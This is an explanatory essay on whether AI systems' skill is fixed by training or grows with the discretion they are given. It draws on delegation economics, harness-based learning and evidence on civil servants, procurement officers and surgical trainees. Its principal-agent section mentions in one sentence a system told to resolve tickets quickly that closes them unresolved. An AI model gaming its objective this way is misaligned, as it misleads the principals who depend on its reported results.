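# Is AI capability fixed at training or cultivated by discretion granted in use?

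## What does it mean for capability to be fixed or cultivated?

Delegation means giving someone a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Economists and political scientists have argued since at least the 1990s that the amount of authority affects both which decisions people make and how good they become at deciding. A superior who reserves every decision may end up with subordinates who never learn to decide well. Organisations now delegate work to AI systems too, but these systems get most of their skill in a different way, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

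A junior official who takes over water permits at an environmental agency spends a few years learning its records system, the reasons behind each discharge limit and the habits of the firms that apply. The learning is slow, and much of it would be useless in another job, but she does it because the agency will leave the permit decisions to her and she cares how they come out. Her capability is cultivated, because it grows with the discretion she has to use it. An AI model given the same job already has the chemistry and the statutes, because a developer trained it on them months before. The agency may let it recommend decisions for a person to sign or let it issue the permits itself, but neither choice will normally change the numbers inside the model. On this picture, the model's capability was fixed before the agency received it.

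### Principals, agents and discretion

In economics, the party that delegates a task is the principal, and the party that carries it out is the agent. AI developers often use "agent" more narrowly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses the word only for a system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The economic sense also covers a system that only gives advice.

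Principals limit their agents' authority because an agent's decisions can differ from those the principal would make. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account in 1976, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises and applies to machines. Delegation brings agency costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the value lost because their decisions still differ. On this account, an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so it lacks the usual motives for diverging, such as an employee's preference for leisure or a bigger department. The principal still has some reason to limit its authority. Nobody can write an objective down completely, so a system told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. It may also act on information that the principal never saw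 and would have rejected.

Discretion, or latitude, is the range of actions an agent may take without someone else's approval. In *Slackers and Zealots*, a formal study of civil servants, Gailmard and Patty (2007) represent it as a single number, D. Policies lie along a line, and an official with discretion D may choose any policy from −D to D. For an AI system, the range is a set of permissions that specify which data it may read, which tools it may use, and which actions it may take.

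The simplest difference in discretion is between advising and acting. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describing two programs that calculate which action would score best on some measure. One displays the result for a person to consider, and the other carries out the action. Both do the same calculation and differ only in whether they are permitted to act on it. If all AI systems worked this way, discretion and skill would be unrelated.

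However, an AI system's written permissions can differ from the discretion it has in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over the decision. A superior who knows too little to judge a proposal will approve it anyway. An agency that approves every recommendation from its AI system without reading it has given the system discretion in practice, whatever the rules require.

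### Capability and competence on the job

"Skill" can mean either capability or competence on the job, and the argument about AI depends partly on which one is meant. Capability is what a system can do when it has good prompts, the right equipment and permission to act. Competence on the job is how well it does a particular organisation's work, which also requires local knowledge. A model that reviews permits may have more knowledge of chemistry than anyone at the agency but lack the information that the agency once promised a town tighter limits on its river.

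Theories of delegation are mostly about local expertise. Gailmard and Patty call the expertise they study "endogenous, costly, and relationship specific", meaning that officials acquire it only if something induces them to, that acquiring it takes effort, and that it loses much of its value outside the relationship. Their examples are the fine points of the policy process, an agency's accounting and records system, and the details of policy in one field. They say the argument does not extend to general and portable skills, since the wider labour market already rewards people for those. The restriction is mild, because their results need only some part of a skill's value to disappear when the official leaves. But it does exclude general skills such as an official's training in chemistry, which never depended on the agency letting her make decisions. The fair comparison is therefore between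 her local expertise and the model's competence in the same job, rather than the model's general capability.

### Weights and harness

In training, a developer sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Deployment puts the system to use on real tasks. Developers may keep updating the model after deployment, so training in the full sense includes those later rounds too.

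The weights are only part of a working system. Around them sits the harness: the instructions, memory, skill files, tools and control code that shape what the model does. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI systems improve over a run of professional assignments, puts the two parts into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness retains, and e for the experience available at step n. U is the procedure that turns experience into a new state. Learning can change the weights, the harness, or both. The weights usually stay frozen during use, but s can still change. A permit system might keep a file on each river and consult it the next time an application comes in. Its weights would be the ones the developer shipped, but it could come to handle applications quite differently than it did on the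 first day. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which applies the vocabulary of principals and agents to AI, makes the general point that an artificial agent is not fixed at delegation and may keep learning after it receives its authority.

### The argument and its gaps

The argument under test has four premises, though the last doubles as its conclusion:

1. Human experts build skill only if they have latitude to use it.
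2. An AI system's skill comes from training, which the system neither chooses nor pays for.
3. Latitude in use adds little to that skill.
4. Limiting an AI system's discretion therefore costs little.

The premise about human experts matters less to the argument than its position at the start suggests. Even if officials learned just as much under close control, limits on AI systems could still have few drawbacks. The premise provides a contrast, since it gives managers a reason to allow people some discretion, and that reason supposedly does not apply to machines.

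The best support for the view that it lapses comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Drexler argues that learning and competence, which normally occur together in people, can be separated in software. A human expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert, but such cases are rare. In AI the separation is standard practice, and each released version can be a stable system that performs tasks without learning. Even a system that learned from rewards in training uses its skill afterwards without receiving any.

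That supports the premise about training, but it does not show that latitude in use adds little. A model could owe nearly all its capability to training and still gain something from the harness, and that small local gain may be what the agency most needs. Drexler also points out that developers can pool the experience of many deployed systems to build the next version, as when self-driving cars send back data from millions of miles a day. Each car's capability is fixed while it drives, but later versions can be built from the data the cars collect, which depends on where they are allowed to go.

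Branwen takes the opposite side in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues that AI systems with the freedom to act will also become better at inference and learning, because the methods that learn to choose actions can also choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside memory. But much of the evidence concerns choices inside a computation or the training process, such as which parts of an input deserve attention. A developer can allow all of these while the agency still requires a signature for every permit. The evidence on experiments is closer to discretion in deployment. A procedure that picks its next trial based on earlier results can beat a fixed schedule, in some statistical designs by 50% or more, but it is unclear how often a deployed AI system is in the position of an experimenter.

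The argument usually comes with a second claim, that the incentive to invest remains but has moved from the expert to the developer, who paid for the model to learn chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company spends that much because it expects customers. Latitude might then still matter indirectly, since a developer who expects customers to keep AI systems in an advisory role has less reason to train them to act alone. A developer with thousands of customers also wouldn't normally study one agency's promises about one river. That work would fall to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

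### Incentive, practice and track record

Latitude can matter in three ways, and the premise that it adds little looks quite different depending on which one is in play.

Under the incentive effect, latitude raises skill by giving the agent a reason to learn. Aghion and Tirole argue that an agent with the right to decide has more reason to gather information, since the principal can no longer overrule the agent's choice. The official reads toxicology reports in the evening because she will use what she learns to make the decision. The case for fixed capability is strongest here, because a model in use makes no comparable choice about its own training, which the developer has already paid for.

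The practice effect arises because some experience comes only from acting, and an agent without that experience stays less skilled however keen it is. *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations* (Carbonara, 1999) extends the economic model of delegation to several periods in which subordinates acquire expertise by doing the job. The effect does not depend on the agent having a career or preferences, so it could hold for an AI system, provided that the harness or a later round of training retains what the system learned.

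The practice effect is easy to overstate, because a system can learn during use without being given latitude. An advisory system can learn how its recommendations fared if someone tells it. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, with weights frozen, though some of that gain may come from the second try alone. An evaluator supplied the feedback, and the systems needed no extra authority to receive it. The practice effect covers only what is learned from actions that an approval requirement would have prevented. For example, if a reviewer always strikes out an unusual permit condition, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

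The track-record effect changes what the principal knows about the agent's skill without changing the skill itself. Anthropic found a pattern of this sort among users of Claude Code, its programming tool, which by default asks for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, so they seem to have kept watching. Growing trust is a natural explanation, but some users may only have been adjusting the settings to their taste, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up early. The pattern could arise without the model learning anything.

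The argument can therefore be right on one point and wrong on another. A permit system with no motive to learn might still keep good notes on what happened after each decision it made alone. The argument would be right that there is no incentive effect, but tight limits would still leave the system less competent than it could have been. If the system kept no notes and could not be retrained, latitude would add nothing to its skill. Limits may still have a drawback in that case, because an agency that never lets the system act alone has little evidence on whether the agency could stop countersigning its decisions.

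### Immediate and lasting cost

Limiting an agent's discretion immediately reduces how much work gets done, because applications wait for a signature and staff spend hours checking decisions that were sound. It can also have a lasting effect by preventing the agent from building skill. Lifting the limit makes it possible to distinguish the two effects, since the immediate loss stops at once and any shortfall that remains comes from the skill the agent didn't build.

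Let V(k, D) be the value of a week's work by an agent with skill k and discretion D. Cutting discretion to a lower level D′ lowers the value of each week's work by V(k, D) − V(k, D′) while the limit holds. This difference can be negative, in which case the limit raises the value of the work by preventing bad decisions. Suppose also that the agent's skill reaches only k′ under the limit, when it would otherwise have reached k. After the principal restores discretion to D, the agency still loses V(k, D) − V(k′, D) a week until the agent catches up.

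If an agent's skill really is fixed, k′ equals k and a limit causes no lasting loss. The immediate loss may well be larger for a very capable system, since the limit blocks more valuable work. So even if latitude adds little to skill, concluding that limits do little harm requires a further assumption, either that the work forgone today is worth little or that the errors avoided make up for it. The track-record effect is part of the immediate loss. It builds no skill, but without a record the principal may keep an unnecessary limit for years, and the immediate loss recurs every week.

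Both sides of the dispute between fixed and cultivated capability can accept that signatures take time. They disagree mainly about the lasting effect, which is whether k′ falls short of k. For software, the answer need not depend on any single principal. An official who has had no decisions to make for five years cannot take on a colleague's experience, but AI systems can, because, as Drexler notes, knowledge passes between them by download. An agency could give its own system little discretion and later install a version that had learned under someone else's looser rules. That version still would not know about the promise about the river, because no other copy of the model has had occasion to learn of it.

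## Why would an expert build skill only when given latitude?

The official who issues water permits gains much of her local knowledge by spending her own evenings on old files. Whether she finds the effort worthwhile depends on how likely she is to act on what she learns rather than be overruled by her director. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this choice. In all of them, her latitude affects how much she learns, but not all of them imply that more latitude leads to more learning. Whether real officials behave as the models predict is an empirical question.

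### When the principal can overrule

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. The principal's best project brings her a profit B. The agent's best project, which may be the same one, brings him a private benefit b, such as a career opportunity or an easier task. On average, the agent gets βb from the principal's best project, and the principal gets αB from the agent's. The numbers α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely their interests agree. Some projects are so bad that neither party would choose a project blindly.

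Both parties can investigate. The agent's effort gives him a probability e of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. The principal's investigation succeeds with probability E. The agent's wage is fixed, so his only incentive to investigate is the private benefit.

Suppose first that the principal keeps formal authority, the right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, and the agent gets βb whether or not he did any work. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite. She approves it, because even a second-best project is worth more to her than none, so the agent has real authority in that case. With g(e) for the cost of his effort, the agent's expected payoff is

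$$U = E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g(e)$$

Now suppose she hands formal authority to the agent. If he is informed, he picks his favourite and she cannot stop him. If he is not, he follows her suggestion when she has one:

$$U^{d} = e\,b + (1-e)\,E\beta b - g(e)$$

The agent raises his effort e until the burden of a little more equals its benefit. Differentiating each payoff with respect to e gives that benefit, which is (1−E)b when the principal can overrule him and b − βEb, or (1−βE)b, when she cannot.

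In an example with b = 0.6, E = 0.5, β = 0.5 and a disutility of effort of e²/2, the marginal disutility is e. The agent chooses e = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under the principal's authority and e = 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 under his own. His effort rises by half, although his ability is the same and learning is no easier.

The difference between the two marginal returns is E(1−β)b, which is 0.15 here. It is zero if E is zero, because a principal who learns nothing never overrules the agent, or if β is 1, because the agent then loses nothing when she overrules him. So formal latitude raises effort in this model only where the principal would otherwise have used her authority against the agent's interests.

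Holding E fixed understates how much delegation increases the agent's effort. A principal who has given up the decision has less reason to investigate, because her marginal return from doing so falls from (1−αe)B to (1−e)B. As E falls, the agent gains less by waiting for her suggestion, so he works harder still. Delegation therefore leaves the agent better informed and the principal less so.

The principal may not want that exchange. Using the numbers above, with E still at 0.5 and her own costs left out, she gets (0.5 + 0.15α)B if she keeps authority and (0.275 + 0.45α)B if she hands it over. Delegating is better for her only if α is above 0.75. At α = 0.5, she gets 0.575B by keeping authority and 0.5B by delegating, even though the agent is more diligent when she delegates. So a principal who tightens control and ends up with a less competent expert has not necessarily made a mistake.

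She can also keep the right to decide and still encourage effort by paying less attention. If E dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent would choose an effort of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, the same as under full delegation. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. A manager who only promised to stay away could still interfere, but an overloaded one lacks the time.

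Not all supervision discourages effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with monitoring for misconduct, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes the agent behave better. Initiative suffers when a superior investigates the same question as the agent and replaces his answer with hers. In an intermediate arrangement, the agent may start a project without approval, but the principal keeps a costly power to stop it, which she will use only when the project would do her serious harm. The agent's initiative then falls between its levels under full control and full delegation.

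### Skill that is worth little elsewhere

Aghion and Tirole's agent gathers information for one decision, whereas a skill lasts for years and may be useful to other employers. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) explains why this affects who pays for training. General training is equally useful in many firms. A doctor who trains at one hospital can work at another, and Becker noted that well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Specific training raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Examples range from learning how a particular organisation works to the extreme case of training as an astronaut.

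In a competitive labour market, an employer cannot profit from paying for general training, because other firms would bid up the trained worker's wage by the full value of the skill. The worker pays instead, by accepting a lower wage while she learns. If she could produce $40,000 worth of work in a year and her training costs $10,000, she earns $30,000 that year and collects the whole return later. Becker traces her incentive to a kind of property right, since "a skill cannot be used without permission of the person possessing it". The training can be worthwhile even without latitude in her current job, because she can take the skill to another job.

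In practice, payments don't always follow this pattern. Loewenstein and Spletzer, using survey data on young American workers, found that employers often pay for training that appears general, including outside seminars and courses at vocational schools. Who paid for training therefore doesn't reliably show whether the skill is general. The point about portability still holds, because a worker can take a skill with her whoever paid for it.

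Specific skill is riskier for both sides, because whichever side pays for the training loses its investment if the other ends the employment. Becker's solution is for them to share the cost and the return in the same proportions. With an even split, the worker in the example would earn $35,000 during training. Afterwards she would earn more than any other firm would offer, which gives her a reason to stay, but less than she produces, which gives the firm a reason to keep her.

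Sharing works only if the parties can rely on the later payments, and often they cannot. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a skill costs an official 6 to acquire and is worth 10 to her agency but nothing elsewhere. Once she has it, the 6 is spent, and she and the agency can bargain only over the 10. An even split gives her 5, less than she spent. She foresees this and never learns the skill, although together they would have gained 4. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains, an investment with little value in other uses faces this problem when contracts are incomplete, and one remedy is to bring both parties into a single firm.

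An official already works inside the organisation and rarely bargains over her salary, but she can still lose the benefit of building expertise. Gailmard and Patty point out that her job may end before she can make full use of what she learned, or her superiors may use her knowledge to support policies she dislikes. In their model, secure tenure protects her against the first risk and discretion against the second.

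### Slackers and zealots

The players are a legislature and an official. The outcome of a policy is the sum of the policy itself and conditions that nobody can see without expertise, such as how a river will respond to a discharge limit. The legislature wants the outcome to be as close as possible to zero. Some officials, whom Gailmard and Patty call zealots, care about the outcome too and prefer one somewhere above zero. Others, the slackers, care only about pay. The game runs as follows:

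1. The legislature sets the official's discretion D for the first period.
2. The official finds out whether she is a zealot or a slacker, which the legislature cannot observe.
3. She decides whether to become an expert at a cost c.
4. Chance settles the conditions, and she sees them only if she is an expert.
5. She picks a policy between −D and D.
6. She chooses between staying and leaving for a better-paid job elsewhere. If she chooses to stay, she succeeds with probability p, which represents the security of her tenure.
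7. The legislature sets discretion for the second period, knowing whether the official has become an expert. If she has left, a newcomer takes her place.

A slacker never acquires expertise. She leaves after the first period because the other job pays more, and expertise wouldn't benefit her there. She also doesn't care about policy before she leaves.

A zealot has something to gain. Let G₁ be what expertise adds to the first period's policy, measured by how much she values the improvement. Let G₂ be how much better the second period's policy will be, again in her eyes, if she stays on as an expert than if a newcomer takes over. With w for the outside wage and r for the government wage, she becomes an expert if

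$$G_1 + p\,[\,G_2 - (w-r)\,] \ge c$$

Gailmard and Patty assume that c is greater than G₁, so one period of using the expertise is never enough to justify acquiring it. Suppose that c is 10, G₁ is 6, G₂ is 7 and staying costs the expert 1 in pay. If p is her chance of keeping her job, she learns only if 6 + 6p is at least 10, which requires p to be at least two-thirds. If the legislature cuts her future discretion so that G₂ falls to 4.5, she doesn't learn even when she is certain to keep her job, because the total is only 9.5. She needs both enough future discretion and enough job security to expect that she, rather than somebody else, will exercise it.

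The legislature gives an official no discretion if it knows she has not learned, because she would be no better than the legislature at choosing policy and would move it towards her own preference. An expert would also move policy towards her preference, but she can adjust it to conditions that the legislature cannot see. If that gain is large enough, the legislature wants her to have discretion. It does not have to promise this in advance, because granting discretion will be in its interest once she is an expert.

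Two outcomes are possible in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does. In a "regime of clerkship", the legislature grants no discretion, nobody acquires expertise, and every official leaves after one period. Under "politicized competence", zealots acquire expertise and try to stay, and the legislature accepts that they will bend policy somewhat. It gives officials an intermediate amount of discretion in their first period because it cannot yet tell the zealots from the slackers. Those who stay get at least as much in the second.

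The legislature would most like a third outcome, in which disinterested experts carry out its wishes. Civil service reformers had hoped for this and called it neutral competence. It cannot be an equilibrium here, because discretion is the only reward for learning and it is worth nothing to someone who doesn't care about policy. Paying all officials more would not help, because slackers would stay in the job but still have no reason to learn.

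The result depends on what the legislature can offer. Gailmard and Patty rule out bonuses for acquiring expertise, partly because the American civil service had made little use of them and partly because a legislature may be unable to tell who has learned. A reliable bonus could motivate a slacker. Experts in this model need a stake in the outcome, but they don't have to disagree with the legislature. Zealots who wanted exactly what the legislature wants would learn and then do as it wished, though Gailmard and Patty think complete agreement is exceptional. The legislature suffers only to the extent that an expert's stake differs from its own.

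Clerkship results when tenure is insecure, expertise is hard to acquire or government pay is too far below what officials could earn elsewhere. More surprisingly, it also results when nearly every potential official is a zealot, because each would then rather take the better-paid job and leave her successor to acquire the expertise. The further a zealot's political aims are from the legislature's, the more she wants expertise, since she has more to lose from policies she hasn't shaped. But beyond some point the legislature refuses her any discretion, so she has no chance to use it.

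Gailmard and Patty stress that all of this applies only to relationship-specific expertise, such as the permit official's knowledge of the river's history. The model still covers a good deal of government work. In their 2013 book, *Learning While Governing*, they dispute the long-standing assumption that officials already have their expertise when they take office. The model also requires that the official bear the cost c, because otherwise there would be nothing for discretion to compensate for.

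### When fewer options encourage learning

In the cases so far, taking latitude away has reduced learning or left it unchanged. Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in a footnote. Suppose the agent already knows of another project that would give him a benefit of 0.4 and the principal a loss. If he has full authority, he can choose that project without investigating anything. Learning then raises his benefit only from 0.4 to 0.6, so with the earlier numbers he chooses an effort of 0.20, less than the 0.30 he chose when the principal could overrule him. The principal can fix this by forbidding that project and delegating the choice among the rest.

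In that example, the principal has an obvious reason for the ban, since the project harms her. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) showed that a ban can help even when the two parties always agree about which action is right. They still disagree about how much effort the agent should make, because only the agent has to make it, while both benefit from the better decision.

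Szalay's introductory example has three situations and three actions, and it can be adapted to permits. A river may be robust, middling or fragile, and the official can set a loose, medium or strict limit on discharges. The agency and the official each receive the payoff in the table, so neither has a reason to prefer a wrong limit.

| River (probability) | Loose limit | Medium limit | Strict limit |
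|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (3/8) | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| Middling (1/4) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Fragile (3/8) | −16 | −4 | 0 |

An official who knows nothing about the river should choose the medium limit. It is wrong three times in four but never badly wrong, and its average payoff is −3. If she investigates, she can always choose correctly and get 0, so investigating is worth 3 to her and another 3 to the agency. If the effort lowers her payoff by 3.5, she won't investigate, although the better choice would be worth 6 to her and the agency together.

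Now suppose the agency forbids the medium limit. An uninformed official has to guess between the extremes and averages −7. An informed one averages −1, nearly as well as before, because she sets the wrong limit only when the river is middling. Investigating is now worth 6 to her, so she does it at a cost of 3.5. The agency's payoff rises from −3 to −1, while hers, net of that cost, falls from −3 to −4.5. A payment of between 1.5 and 2 from the agency would therefore leave both better off. The ban benefits the pair whenever investigating costs between 3 and 4. Below 3, she would have investigated anyway. Above 4, investigating and the occasional wrong limit together cost the pair more than they gain.

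The same payoffs can be used to compare other restrictions:

| Limits the official may impose | Average payoff if uninformed | Average payoff if informed | Value of learning to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, medium or strict | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loose or strict | −7 | −1 | 6 |
| Loose or medium | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium only | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Two of these rules leave her exactly two options, but removing the medium limit doubles her incentive to learn, while removing the strict limit halves it. Counting the permitted actions would not distinguish these two rules, nor would using a single number like Gailmard and Patty's D, which narrows the range from the outside and always removes the extremes first. Her incentive disappears entirely only under the rule that leaves her no choice.

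Szalay's full model has a continuous range of actions, and the best restriction has the same form. It forbids a gap of actions around the one that looks best before anyone has investigated, and leaves the extremes available. The gap always hurts an agent who has learned nothing, but it hurts an informed agent only when the best action turns out to lie inside it. The best width depends on how much the agent already cares about good decisions. Restrictions help only when the agent cares a moderate amount, because an agent who cares very little would need too large a push and one who cares a great deal needs none. In one numerical case, the best gap covers about 4.5% of the possible actions when all situations are equally likely and about 17% when nearly all the probability lies at the extremes. Szalay suggests that some courts already work this way, since a judge must either acquit or convict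 and cannot choose a verdict in between.

The restriction works only if the principal can stick to it. If the river turns out to be middling, the official and the agency would both prefer to make an exception. But if the official expects exceptions, she can skip the investigation, report that the river is middling and ask for the medium limit. Szalay's argument therefore suits rules that are hard to change case by case, such as laws.

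Later work shows that the result also depends on how the agent learns. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) examines a setting in which forbidding the safest action would again make the agent learn more, but the principal gains nothing because the agent can no longer take that action when it is right. Leaving every option open is always among the best policies in that setting. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) looks at an agent who decides whether to buy one fixed piece of information. The principal then always gains from adding options that make any information more useful to the agent. According to that paper, Szalay's conclusion requires the principal to know how the agent acquires information and what the agent believed beforehand. An agency will seldom know that much about its officials. Szalay's result refutes a general rule that restrictions discourage learning, but it is not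 a reason to expect that most restrictions help.

Career concerns can encourage or discourage an expert's effort. Szalay notes that an agent who wants to impress future employers may work hard enough without any restriction. In *Constraining to Motivate*, Liu (2021) considers agents who avoid costly investigation and do whatever is politically safe because they worry about how their decisions look. Limiting their options changes how each remaining one affects their reputation, which can give them a reason to investigate again.

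A gap can still be worthwhile when the two parties disagree. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) study an agent who prefers higher decisions than the principal does. The best rule caps high decisions to contain the bias and leaves a gap around the agent's initial favourite to encourage investigation. Under some conditions on the cost of learning, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. Similarly, Gailmard and Patty's legislature tolerates zealots because they are the only officials who will learn.

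Latitude can also affect what an expert chooses to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models an expert who can study which action would be best for himself and which would be best for the decision maker. If he has the authority to act, he learns which action is best for himself and takes it. If he can only advise, the decision maker will discount advice that rests on his interests alone. In some cases, this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both, and the decision maker then does better by taking advice than by delegating. An official who can only advise may therefore still have good reason to learn, if her advice can change the decision.

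## Does the evidence on human experts bear this out?

An ideal test would randomly give some officials more discretion than others, wait a few years, then put both groups under the same rules and compare what they know. Using the same rules would separate lasting skill from time saved on approvals. Few studies of real experts do all of this. Laboratory experiments can control who has authority, but they usually last an hour or two. Surveys and hospital records cover real careers, but they cannot easily show whether discretion made people more skilled or skilled people were given more discretion.

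### Authority and effort in the laboratory

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game and ran it with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Each pair, a principal and an agent, saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid them 10 points each. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's best project, one was the agent's, and the rest paid nothing. Each player earned 40 points from their own best project and either 20 or 35 from the other player's.

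The principal first decided whether to keep the right to pick a card or give that right to the agent. Each player then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of learning every card's value. Players gave up points in proportion to the square of their effort, up to 25 points. The player without the right to pick could only recommend a card.

In all but one session, agents chose two efforts in each round, one in case the principal kept authority and one in case she gave it up, before they knew which would apply. The experiment therefore compares the same people under both rules. The table shows their average effort alongside the model's prediction for players who care only about expected points.

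| Points from the other player's project (principal / agent) | Principal in charge: predicted | Principal in charge: actual | Agent in charge: predicted | Agent in charge: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 35 | 25 | 22.8 | 45 | 68.1 |
| 20 / 20 | 25 | 14.3 | 55 | 68.3 |
| 35 / 35 | 35 | 26.5 | 45 | 58.7 |
| 35 / 20 | 35 | 17.3 | 55 | 65.1 |

Authority raised agents' effort by more than the model predicts in all four versions, with increases of 32 to 54 points rather than 10 to 30. Much of the shortfall among subordinates came from people who made no effort at all. Depending on the version, agents without authority chose zero effort between 28.5% and 50.3% of the time, although the first 5 points of effort cost only 0.06 of a point. They seem to have understood the game, because they planned to work about as hard as everyone else if they got authority. Fehr and colleagues suggest that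 they wanted to avoid the regret of finding their best card and then watching the principal pick a different one. Lack of authority discouraged only a minority this strongly, so the harm from tight control may depend a lot on who is being controlled.

Delegation left the agent far better informed, but the principal's loss of knowledge largely offset this gain. Principals who kept authority chose average efforts between 48 and 66, while those who delegated chose between 16 and 21. Both players' average efforts together imply that at least one of them knew the cards only slightly more often when the principal delegated (about 67% to 73% of rounds) than when she kept authority (about 62% to 71%). An agency may lose little when its director overrules her officials if she can investigate each river herself, but it would lose more if she has hundreds of permits to sign.

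In theory, tightening control can be sensible, but for many of these principals it was not. In the two versions of the game where delegating paid, they delegated only 35.5% and 42.7% of the time, and those who did earned about 30% and 45% more. Principals seem to have kept control partly because they disliked being overruled. Another version made overruling impossible by preventing the player without authority from investigating or making recommendations, and principals delegated 67.1% of the time. In a comparable version that allowed overruling, they delegated 41.3% of the time, even though delegating paid better in that version.

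The experiment is good evidence that incentives affect information gathering. But what players learned about one set of cards was useless in the next round, so they weren't building a skill. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same motive would keep an official reading old files for three years.

### Civil servants under political control

The closest evidence on lasting expertise comes from American civil servants. Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, defines politicisation as the concentration of policy influence among political appointees. It can reduce an agency's expertise because experienced staff leave and those who remain invest less in learning. Richardson tested this in a 2019 article in *The Journal of Politics*, using an original survey of federal executives. Executives whose policy views differed from those of the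 appointees above them were more likely to see their agency as politicised. Those who did were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise.

This is roughly what Gailmard and Patty would predict, since in their model discretion gives only officials who care about policy a reason to learn. The result suggests an incentive effect, because an official with less influence can still read the files if she wants to. However, the survey covered activities that build expertise, not expertise itself. An executive who has lost interest in the job may also learn less and view the appointees more negatively. And someone who plans to leave has less reason to learn however much discretion she has, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from lost influence and how much from a shorter expected career.

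Departures are better documented than learning. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, cite several studies that found more civil servants left after the presidency changed parties, particularly those in senior posts and those whose views were furthest from the new president's. An agency can lose much of its expertise this way without any individual learning less. There is also some evidence of lower motivation among current staff. *The interactive effects of professionalism and politicization* (2025) reports that professionalism is associated with greater engagement at work in US agencies, but that the association is weaker where there are more political appointees. Engagement could lead to learning, but the two are quite different.

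Historical reforms offer stronger evidence about performance, though weaker evidence about latitude. Moynihan's *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* cites research showing that merit systems helped police departments reduce violent crime, and that the American postal system performed better after civil service rules arrived in the 1880s. Those rules changed who got hired and how secure their jobs were, and either change could improve performance without giving officials more freedom to decide.

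### More autonomy for government buyers

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) came closer to the ideal design. It reports a field experiment in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, with about 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for government offices with monitors' approval. The experiment shifted authority from the monitors to a randomly chosen group of officers. Autonomy alone lowered the prices they paid by about 9%, with no loss of quality.

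The saving was larger where the monitor had tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, which suggests officers were mostly making better use of skill they already had. An officer who has always known where to find cheap printer paper can save money as soon as nobody delays the order. Officers with autonomy also spent more time on procurement, so some may have learned something too. The 9% saving is evidence of the immediate effect of control, but without a later comparison under equal rules, it provides little evidence about the lasting effect.

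### Surgeons who operate alone less often

Trainee surgeons have strong career reasons to learn even if no one lets them operate alone. If they still need independence to become good, it is more likely because it gives them practice than because it motivates them. *Early Autonomy May Contribute to an Increase in the General Surgical Workforce* explains that American surgical training has included graduated responsibility since William Halsted established the model in the late nineteenth century.

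That independence has shrunk in at least some fields. *The risk of revision surgery after trainee-led primary total hip replacement* reports that, among its trainee-led operations, the share done without supervision fell from 62.4% in 2005–2010 to 40.8% in 2015–2020. A review, *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology*, cites a 44% fall in the urology cases that residents completed autonomously. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* used data from the surgical robot and found that senior trainees performed on average 15% or 23% of the operation, depending on the measure.

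Many trainees also finish unready to work alone, at least on difficult operations. Dann, Picart and colleagues analysed 1,694 evaluations of final-year residents from 95 American programmes (*SIMPL data, complex procedures*, 2026). Supervising surgeons rated the resident competent in 32.4% of operations on the gullet and upper stomach and in 40.7% of weight-loss operations. They reported giving "meaningful autonomy", meaning little or no active help, in 38.2% and 50.7% respectively.

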